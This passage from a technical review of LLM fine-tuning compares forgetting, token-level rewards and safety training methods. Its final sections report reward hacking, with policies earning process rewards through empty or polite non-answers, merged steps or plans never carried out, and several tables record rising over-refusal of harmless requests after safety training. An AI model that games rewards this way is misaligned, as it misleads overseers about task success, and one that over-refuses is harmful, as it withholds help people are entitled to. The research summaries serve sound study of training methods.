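| Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Fine-tuning could severely damage the model's conversational ability. The model won 41.6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons before training, none after fine-tuning on Countdown, and 42.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on Countdown.

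The relationship with drift was much weaker than in the earlier study. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(q ‖ p) and the loss on other tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation (0.52²). The 71 per cent in *RL's Razor* isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a curve, which can fit more closely than a line.

Some individual results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that larger divergence means more forgetting. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on its own correct answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0, but the model lost 14 points on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also report results for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers and on a larger model's answers,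 across two models and three tasks. The version with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of these six pairs.

The pooled correlation may understate the link within a task. Divergences on Countdown ranged from about 35 to more than 1,200, while those on the knowledge questions stayed below 50, so one line can't fit both well. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. For every model and task in these figures, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss of earlier abilities. KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from fine-tuning quite reliably, but it poorly predicts which of two fine-tuned models will forget more.

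### The source of the training text

Both research groups attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with two more methods. The first trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model, with no penalties for wrong ones, and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The second, a relative of DPO called SimPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. GRPO and SimPO both use judgments of whole responses, so reward granularity can't explain the difference between them.

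Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for why GRPO causes little forgetting. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without a KL penalty as with one, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which uses the plain reward without GRPO's comparison within a group, learned less but kept earlier abilities nearly as well.

Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers caused little or no forgetting, even when the model wrote new answers only at the start of each pass through the prompts. Fine-tuning only on answers from the original model caused severe forgetting, even though the model had written those itself too.

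How many weights change also depends on where the training text comes from. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO on text unlike the model's own left only 6.8 to 7.7 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4 per cent for the Tülu model, which had first been fine-tuned towards its DPO data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.8 per cent.

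The 91.2 per cent figure comes from training similar to the kind that caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and settings differed, but they are a reason not to treat a small number of changed weights as evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

On-policy training has limits too. Chen and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with simple bell curves, one for earlier knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and barely changed the first, but the model began to lose earlier knowledge when the new task was very far from anything it already did. Reinforcement learning also has nothing to reinforce if the model never samples a good answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning can supply one.

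### What finer rewards might add

Training with one score for a whole response can leave most predictions nearly unchanged, partly because random pushes largely cancel out. If a harmless word receives 10,000 equal pushes, each up or down at random, the net push is typically about 100. If another word receives 55 per cent of its 10,000 pushes upwards, its net push is about 1,000. Real updates are less tidy because they vary in size and share the same weights, but a modest tendency in one direction can still outweigh a good deal of noise.

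Finer rewards could remove some of the remaining noise and so reduce drift for the same improvement. They could also increase drift if the token reward consistently favours the wrong words, because averaging over more samples doesn't cancel a consistent error.

A fair test would train the same model on the same prompts with response, segment and token rewards, then compare the results at equal reward or equal KL divergence. Comparing them after the same number of steps would be misleading, because a method that learns faster will usually have drifted further from the starting model. None of these studies includes such a test, and there doesn't seem to be a published one. TDPO's results at equal divergence come close, but TDPO changes the KL constraint and still uses preference judgements of whole responses.

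The document-retrieval experiment by Zhao and colleagues keeps GRPO fixed and changes only the reward. The model with token rewards put the right document first slightly more often and ranked it a little higher overall. On a scale that gives a right document 100 for first place, 50 for second and 33 for third, the average rose from 50.86 to 51.10 on one dataset and from 55.24 to 56.10 on the other. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the token rewards changed the model more narrowly or made it forget less.

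## Limiting a change to chosen tokens

Developers can apply a reward, a penalty or a training loss only to chosen tokens. The rest of the model's behaviour still changes to some degree because it depends on the same weights. For a small update, a short calculation shows which other predictions change and by how much.

### How an update reaches other tokens

Take a policy-gradient step on a single token y, which follows the text s and has the advantage A. The step adds η A ∇ log p(y | s) to the weights, where η is the step size. Now take any other token z after any other text s′. If the step is small, the log-probability of z changes by about

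Δ log p(z | s′) ≈ η A ⟨ ∇ log p(z | s′), ∇ log p(y | s) ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when similar changes to the weights would make both tokens more likely, and negative when the changes would conflict.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the log-probability of 1968 is (2, 1) in an answer about Apollo 11, where the year is wrong, and (1, 1) in an answer about the Prague Spring, where it is correct. An update penalizes only the wrong date, with a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of −1. The wrong date's log-probability falls by 0.5, because its gradient has an inner product of 5 with itself. The correct date's log-probability also falls, by 0.3, because the inner product of the two gradients is 3. This cuts the correct date's probability by about 26 per cent. A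 token whose gradient is (1, −2) keeps the same probability, because its inner product with (2, 1) is zero.

When the reward covers a whole response, the change in z is a sum of such terms, one for each token. Rewarding a single token leaves only that token's term, but it does not reduce the token's overlap with the rest of the model's behaviour.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a formula of this kind to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Training a model to refuse one harmful prompt can also make it refuse a harmless prompt if the gradients for the two prompts overlap enough.

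Overlap can also make a preferred response less likely under DPO. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, one step changes those log-probabilities in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖², respectively. With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the changes are proportional to −1 and −4, so both responses become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

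### Where a penalized token's probability goes

A penalty on a token y also affects the other candidates at the same position. The model computes a raw score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the scores is 1 − p(y) for y and −p(j) for every other token j. A penalty reverses the signs, so it lowers y's score and raises each alternative's score in proportion to that alternative's probability.

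Suppose a model has three possible first words for its answer to a harmful request: "I", as in "I can't help with that", "Sorry" and "Sure". A unit-sized penalty on "Sure" has these effects:

| First word | Probability before (%) | Change in score | Probability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70 | +0.70 | 80.6 |
| Sorry | 25 | +0.25 | 18.3 |
| Sure | 5 | −0.95 | 1.1 |

The penalty works, but "Sorry" also loses more than a quarter of its probability, because the score for "I" rises by more. In the earlier example, in which 1968 started at 50 per cent, both alternatives gained. An unlikely token has little probability to lose, so penalizing it mostly moves probability among the other tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalized output is less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes a similar concentration for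 whole responses. Repeatedly penalizing text the model rarely writes can therefore make its answers less varied.

The table shows what would happen if training could adjust the three scores directly. In a real model, the scores depend on shared weights, so overlap with other texts adds to these effects.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Training on whole responses can still produce a change concentrated in a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. It measured the KL divergence between each model and its chat version at every token position in harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

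The opening words account for much of the difference in behaviour between Llama's chat version and the base model. The chat version began 96.1 per cent of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The training could therefore prevent many harmful answers just by changing the first few words. This left a weakness, because if an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the chat version often continues much as the base model would.

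Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by the size of the gradients. If the model already expects a token, the token's probability p is high, so 1 − p is small and so is the update. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even an untrained model can complete the refusal, so the later words produce only small updates. Their proof assumes that these later words are almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, however, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. This means 1 − p also averaged around 0.5, so predictable endings can explain only part of why the updates concentrate in the early tokens.

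*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive contributions from more terms in the loss.

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the training data lack answers that start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, because people don't write example answers that way. A model that has learned to refuse from its first word also rarely samples a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so training has almost no chance to penalize what would follow. This explanation fits their measurements more directly, because they measured the divergence along harmful answers rather than along refusals. Token-level rewards would leave the same gap, since they too can score only the text that the model samples.

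### Extending the change, or protecting it

To fill this gap, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further. In half of the safety training, the text began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also mixed in the model's own original answers to ordinary instructions so that it would keep answering those the same way.

After the extra training, the model diverged more from the untrained model on the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. When given the opening of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued harmfully in 42 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening. After the extra training, it did so in 3 to 5 per cent. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

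Their other remedy leaves the change shallow and protects it during later fine-tuning. Customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can undo its safety training even when the data are harmless. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's usual gradient by

2σ(−βₜ ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the log-ratio between the token's current probability and its probability in the original chat model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about seven times as likely, the factor is 0.04 for a token in the second to fifth positions and 0.90 for a later one. A larger βₜ therefore does hold a token closer to its original probability, unlike the token budgets in Se-DPO, whose formula doesn't quite match that description.

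After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 88.9 per cent of Llama's answers to harmful requests were harmful without the constraint, compared with 4.6 per cent with it. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent without the constraint and to 3.2 per cent with it, while the quality of the summaries was nearly the same. On school mathematics, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.3 points but did not lower Gemma's.

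*ShallowDefend* (2026) also keeps the change near the start of the response, but it replaces the usual refusal opening with an explicit decision about the request, which then determines how the model replies. Overwriting that decision makes the reply safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on a few early tokens.

### Deep on some prompts, slight on others

Safety training can also cover much more of a response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess whether a request is harmful before answering. A grader model scores whether the reasoning makes this assessment, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The method adds the four scores into a single reward for GRPO.

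Sun and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model at each token position. It stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts. They show this in a chart but don't give the numbers. This suggests that a single advantage per response can change a model deeply on one kind of prompt and only slightly on another.

The method also uses the overlap between gradients to protect the model's reasoning ability. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. A small step that lowers the safety loss will raise the reasoning loss if the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative. In that case the method replaces g_s with

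g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6. The correction removes only the conflicting part of g_s, which leaves (0, 0.8).

Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected safety step does not harm reasoning, as long as the steps are small enough for second-order effects to be negligible. They conclude that the method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability. But g_r is an average over a batch of reasoning problems, and the method first discards the problems that conflict most with the safety update. It may therefore give the least protection to the abilities that the update is most likely to harm.

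The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score for general abilities fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent, or about ten problems. The 14-billion-parameter model gained slightly on the same test.

The larger drawback was an increase in refusals. Before training, the smaller model refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless prompts in three tests of over-refusal. The version with the safety score of 92.8 refused 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3 per cent but made the model slightly less safe. A model's average divergence on general prompts can evidently be low even when it refuses many more harmless ones.

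### SafeSteer: a loss on fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits the training loss to a short list of words associated with refusal. It uses distillation, and the teacher is the same model with a direction associated with refusal added to its internal state at one layer. That direction comes from comparing the model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The teacher refuses almost everything, including a question about how to clean a showerhead.

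The teacher then writes eight refusals to each of the harmless instructions. At each of the first five or seven positions, depending on the model family, one vote goes to each of the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raises most in relative terms. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the list. The first position alone would yield openings such as "I" and "Sorry". The later positions add words that give reasons, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

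During training, the model writes its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts. At each position, the loss is

Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over the 50 listed tokens

where p is the model being trained and q is the teacher. An ordinary distillation loss would sum over the whole vocabulary.

Summing over only the listed tokens also changes the target. The full sum is lowest when the model matches the teacher, but a single term p log(p/q) is lowest when p is q/e, or about 37 per cent of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90 per cent, the restricted loss is lowest when the model gives it 33 per cent. Training therefore moves the model only part of the way towards a teacher that refuses nearly everything, which may help to preserve ordinary answers. The unlisted tokens also change, because the softmax lowers their total probability when the total for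 the listed tokens rises.

Li and colleagues tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one, so the loss compared only the proportions among the listed tokens and no longer limited their total probability. Harmful answers became rarer in three of the four models, but general ability fell in all four, by as much as 4.8 points.

The main results average seven safety tests and five tests of general ability. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its unaltered probabilities.

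| Model | Temperature | Harmful answers, before and after (%) | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 2.87, 0.91 | 71.68, 71.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2.73, 0.97 | 71.31, 71.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4.59, 1.48 | 68.90, 69.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4.40, 2.10 | 68.53, 67.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 5.26, 4.06 | 63.61, 62.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 5.93, 4.88 | 60.08, 55.63 |
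| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3.75, 3.54 | 63.64, 63.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 4.04, 3.91 | 60.21, 60.05 |

The Qwen models became clearly safer at little cost, especially for a method that needs so few prompts. Llama-3-8B barely changed in either respect.

### Does SafeSteer eliminate the cost?

Li and colleagues write that the restricted loss "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax", researchers' term for the drop in general ability caused by safety training. In their abstract, they more cautiously mention minimal degradation, which fits most of the results better.

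Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest exception. At temperature 1, its accuracy on MATH fell from 35.4 to 23.8 per cent, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 47.0 to 40.2. Li and colleagues also cite a chart of the models' internal states as evidence that general abilities are intact. Llama-3.2-3B overlaps almost completely with its original version in that chart, but the chart plots 300 general prompts in two dimensions, so it can easily miss a change that matters in mathematics.

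The restriction reduced the damage. Averaged over MATH and HumanEval at temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.2 points with the restricted loss and 14.5 with a loss on the full vocabulary. Every model scored higher on this average with the restricted loss. Li and colleagues compared only general ability here, so part of the advantage could come from the models learning less from the teacher.

Refusals of harmless requests also rose in the Qwen models, from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Out of 805 requests, that is 14 and 11 more refusals, respectively. The test searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended", so some matches may not be real refusals. Li and colleagues say the trained models don't over-refuse, which is fair given the low absolute rates, but both rates nearly doubled.

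The method also depends heavily on finding the right tokens. When Li and colleagues built the list from Llama-3-8B's own answers instead of the teacher's refusals, it filled up with line breaks. The model learned to insert blank lines, and its rate of harmful answers on one safety test rose from 1 to 75 per cent.

### On-policy self-distillation without a list

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPSA, a method that uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher gets an extra instruction that encourages refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful answer for a harmless one. The model being trained writes an answer without seeing this instruction. Training then reduces the KL divergence between its prediction and the teacher's at every token, without choosing any tokens in advance.

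The gradient is close to zero where the teacher and the model already agree, so the update concentrates where they differ. Fu and colleagues measured this difference for Qwen3-0.6B on 500 harmful prompts and found that it peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. It was especially large on words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and on some formatting marks.

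A model can learn from an instruction only if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with three instructions each. In every model, instructions that changed more answers also led to less harmful behaviour after training.

The comparison is between OPSA and ThinkSafe, which uses the same prompts but fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of its own safe answers. Both methods could change all of the model's weights. The reasoning score is the average across five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

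| Model | Harmful answers, before and after OPSA (%) | Harmless requests refused, before and after OPSA (%) | Reasoning, before and after OPSA | Reasoning after ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9, 15.4 | 0.2, 7.6 | 51.7, 48.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2, 3.9 | 0.0, 20.8 | 71.4, 72.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3, 1.9 | 0.5, 11.3 | 84.0, 86.6 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3, 32.3 | 0.5, 8.7 | 61.2, 60.9 | 57.6 |
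| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8, 8.8 | 0.5, 8.1 | 73.0, 71.8 | 71.1 |

OPSA preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe in all five models, but every model scored lower on both mathematics tests than its original version. Qwen3-0.6B fell most sharply, from 75.7 to 64.1 per cent on MATH500. In the two larger Qwen models, gains in programming offset these losses in the averages.

OPSA's rise in refusals is harder to dismiss than SafeSteer's. The table's figures come from WildBenign, a set of harmless requests of which no original model refused more than 0.5 per cent. Refusals changed much less on XSTest, the other set of harmless requests. The increase occurred even though OPSA's training data included harmless prompts, with a teacher instructed to help.

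OPSA improved robustness most on answers that had already begun badly, which fits the concentration on early tokens. It protected less consistently against persistent rephrasing of a request, where ThinkSafe did better in three of the five models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervising each token. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in its loss, and it also trains on fresh answers from the current model instead of a fixed set. Fresh answers alone greatly reduced forgetting in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, so they could explain much of OPSA's advantage.

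### Few tokens, few prompts or few weights

A change can be narrow because it alters only a few tokens in each response, responses to only a few kinds of prompt, or only a few of the model's weights. A change that is narrow in one of these ways may not be narrow in the others.

A small change inside a model can have a large effect on its behaviour. Li and colleagues made SafeSteer's teacher by adding one direction to the internal state at a single layer, without retraining any weights, and it refused between 96.5 and 100 per cent of harmless requests. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many methods that find the components behind a behaviour and intervene on them. Such methods can make a change easier to locate, but a component may serve many behaviours at once. The sparse weight changes that often follow reinforcement learning therefore don't show that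 a model's behaviour has changed only slightly.

OPSA trains all the weights, though its corrections fall mostly near the start of harmful answers. The chat models Qi and colleagues studied also differed from the same models before chat training mainly in a few early tokens, but those tokens could turn a whole answer into a refusal.

An operator usually wants a change confined to certain prompts. For example, a company that wants its assistant to refuse requests for dangerous instructions needs the refusal to hold throughout the answer, so changing only the first few tokens is not enough. The company also needs the assistant to answer other requests as it did before. Confining the change to a few tokens makes more sense when the fault is local, such as a wrong date or one of the false sentences that Mask-DPO penalizes. Changing only a small set of weights is mainly a practical convenience,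 because the change takes less storage and is easier to remove.

To check whether a change has stayed on the intended prompts, an operator has to test the model on similar prompts, because their gradients are the most likely to overlap. If a model was trained to refuse requests about weapons, questions about cooking or algebra may not reveal unintended changes, and a better test would include a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

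## How models exploit dense rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. With a sparse reward, which arrives only at the end, a model earns reward only if its final answer passes the check. A dense reward scores every step, so the model can also earn reward from steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a boat-racing game in which an agent got points for collecting items as well as for winning. The boat circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. They argue that each extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer less to exploit.

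How training combines step scores also matters. Suppose a process reward model gives every sound step 0.8. If training sums the scores, a correct six-step solution gets 4.8, while ten true but useless remarks get 8. Averaging would give both responses 0.8, which removes the incentive to pad but still doesn't score the solution higher.

### Summed credit and worst-step credit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the hacking of process reward models mainly on summation. Under the usual rule, a step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Their method, PURE, uses the worst remaining score instead. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return of step t is

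Gₜ = min( rₜ, …, rₙ ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Take a response with two good steps followed by a mistake:

| Step | Score | Summed return | Worst-step return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Summation also lets later text offset the mistake. A fourth step with a score of 0.7 would raise the mistake's return from −0.6 to +0.1. Under the worst-step rule, the mistake keeps its −0.6 and the fourth step gets 0.

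PURE needs only a small change to existing training code. It replaces each score with

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

and then adds up the results as usual. The lowest score gets the largest weight, and as the constant T approaches zero, the sum approaches the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues report the summed returns for a real nine-step response about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. An update based on these returns trains the model to plan more and calculate less.

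### Training with PURE

The process reward model in these experiments was trained on human labels of individual steps. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the previous best of 56.5. Cheng and colleagues used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Some runs used only final-answer rewards, some used only step rewards, and some used step rewards on every problem plus final-answer rewards on a tenth of them.

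With summation, training collapsed at step 25, even when the run included the final-answer rewards. By step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 before training. With the worst-step rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and gave these averages:

| Model | Before training (%) | Final-answer rewards (%) | Step rewards (%) | Step rewards and 10% final-answer rewards (%) |
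|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The best result, 53.3 per cent, depends heavily on AMC23, a small test on which the combined rewards reached 82.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for final-answer rewards alone. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was only about 0.6 points. The combination still came first for all three models, and on MATH problems, runs with step rewards matched the accuracy of final-answer rewards in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

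The worst-step rule delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. With step rewards alone, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at about training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on step rewards. The table gives results for the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't include the later decline.

### Three kinds of hacking

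Cheng and colleagues observed models that planned solutions without carrying them out. In one example, a model had to find the value of a trigonometric expression. It wrote seven steps under separate headings, recommending various identities and, in the last step, adding the results to get the final value. It never substituted a number. Each step was reasonable advice, so a scorer that looks for mistakes had little to penalize.

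Other models learned to write the whole solution as a single step. The scorer used blank lines to separate steps, so the models stopped writing blank lines. One single-step response gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, or about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. The models learned this because an early version of the baseline subtracted the group's average score per step at every step, which penalized responses with more steps even when their total reward was the same. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

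In the most common kind of exploit, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far. A polite phrase contains no mistake, and its score can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Final-answer rewards for some of the problems prevented this, because an empty response never contains the right answer.

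The worst-step rule helps explain why this last kind persisted. In the three-step example, stopping after the second step would raise the response's worst score from −0.6 to 0.8. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward, but leaving out a risky step still can.

### What the worst-step rule costs

The rule also loses much of the precision of step scores. In the example, the process reward model correctly identified the third step as the mistake, yet all three steps get −0.6. This resembles GRPO, which gives the whole response one advantage, but credit is somewhat more local here because steps after the worst one get a return of zero.

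Cheng and colleagues defend the shared penalty by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. That is sometimes true, but a correct multiplication doesn't cause the wrong addition that follows it. Summation also passes penalties back to earlier steps, as in the Apollo 11 example. In the nine-step response, the fourth step scored 0.90 but had a return of −0.17.

A larger T gives a compromise. At T = 1, the returns in the three-step example are −0.14, −0.27 and −0.40, so the correct steps get smaller penalties than the mistake. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, however, T = 1 averaged 42.8 per cent, compared with 45.6 for T = 0.1. The strictest version of the rule, T = 0.01, also averaged 42.8.

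### When step scores are the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, reproduced the problem with two public process reward models. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, with no reward for correct answers. They used a single step score as the reward, rather than the sum. The Skywork reward model estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen reward model is designed to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest score.

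With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. The policy had learned to write elaborate, flawed reasoning. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so by this measure style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain.

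With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A worst-score rule is prone to this failure because a sentence that makes no mathematical claim can't contain a mathematical mistake.

The Qwen scorer had looked more robust in an earlier test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for meaningless 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen scorer's at all. A scorer can therefore resist one kind of attack and still be easy for a policy to exploit during training. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, which might have made little progress with any reward.

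The scorers rated individual steps without checking whether the response solved the problem. Changing how the scores were converted into credit couldn't supply that information, so summing the scores can't explain these failures.

### CAPO: a stronger judge and a fixed order

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, try to limit hacking by changing both the judge and the balance of rewards. A general-purpose model with at least 70 billion parameters reads the complete solution, together with the correct answer, and lists the wrong steps. It doesn't predict whether a step will lead to success. The main experiments collect four such lists and combine them by a vote, which reduces the effect of any single misjudgement. The reward for a token is then

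Rₜ = 2C − Eₜ

where C is 1 if the final answer is correct and Eₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. Both are otherwise 0.

| | Token in a correct step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

CAPO gives every token in a correct answer a higher reward than any token in a wrong one, so the step judgements only decide the order within each kind of answer. It then compares each token's reward with the average token reward for the group. Because it doesn't sum rewards over later steps, a padded ending doesn't add to the credit of the steps before it.

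The order disappears if the penalty for wrong steps is too large. When Xie and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, but accuracy declined. They conclude that the model was collecting easy process rewards by writing long, simple and correct steps. The normalization may explain how this happens. With a penalty of 5, the average token reward can fall below zero, so a correct but useless step in a failed answer, which has a reward of 0, gets a positive advantage. The average score over all the benchmarks was 29.4 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 27.4 per cent with a penalty of 5.

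Longer responses aren't always a sign of hacking. In a run with a penalty of 1, CAPO's responses also grew, but accuracy rose with them. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAPO averaged 37.0 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for GRPO. Using a large judge only to mark whole answers also gave 34.5, so the judge alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Rewarding repeated text

Token rewards can also favour repetition. They did so in examples from Yin and colleagues, but segment rewards did not. Yin and colleagues add that a token's contribution often depends on later text that the reward model hasn't yet processed.

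The evidence is coloured text for one repetitive answer about the causes of earthquakes, with no count of how often either model makes this mistake. Token-level rewards also didn't make the trained policies' answers longer, as would be expected. On AlpacaEval, they led to shorter answers than segment-level rewards for all three starting models. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1,744 characters with token-level rewards and 2,264 with segment-level rewards. A reward model can evidently overvalue repeated tokens in one answer without making the policy's answers longer overall.

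### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Some step rewards can't change which policy is best. They need a function Φ, called a potential, that measures how promising any unfinished text is. The reward for moving from text s to text s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count and is usually 1 for language models. *TACO* (2026) recounts that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F to the original reward doesn't change which policies are best, provided the potential is zero once the response has ended.

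When γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate values do for segment advantages, so the added rewards for a complete response come to

Σ F = Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

The added rewards sum to the same total for every response to the prompt. For example, if the potential is 0.5 at the prompt, rises to 0.9 after a good first step and stays there during a useless second step, the added rewards for the two steps are +0.4 and 0. Ending the response adds −0.9, for a total of −0.5. The total is also −0.5 if the response leaves out the useless step or begins with a mistake. Padding therefore doesn't increase the total, and only the original reward can separate good responses from bad ones.

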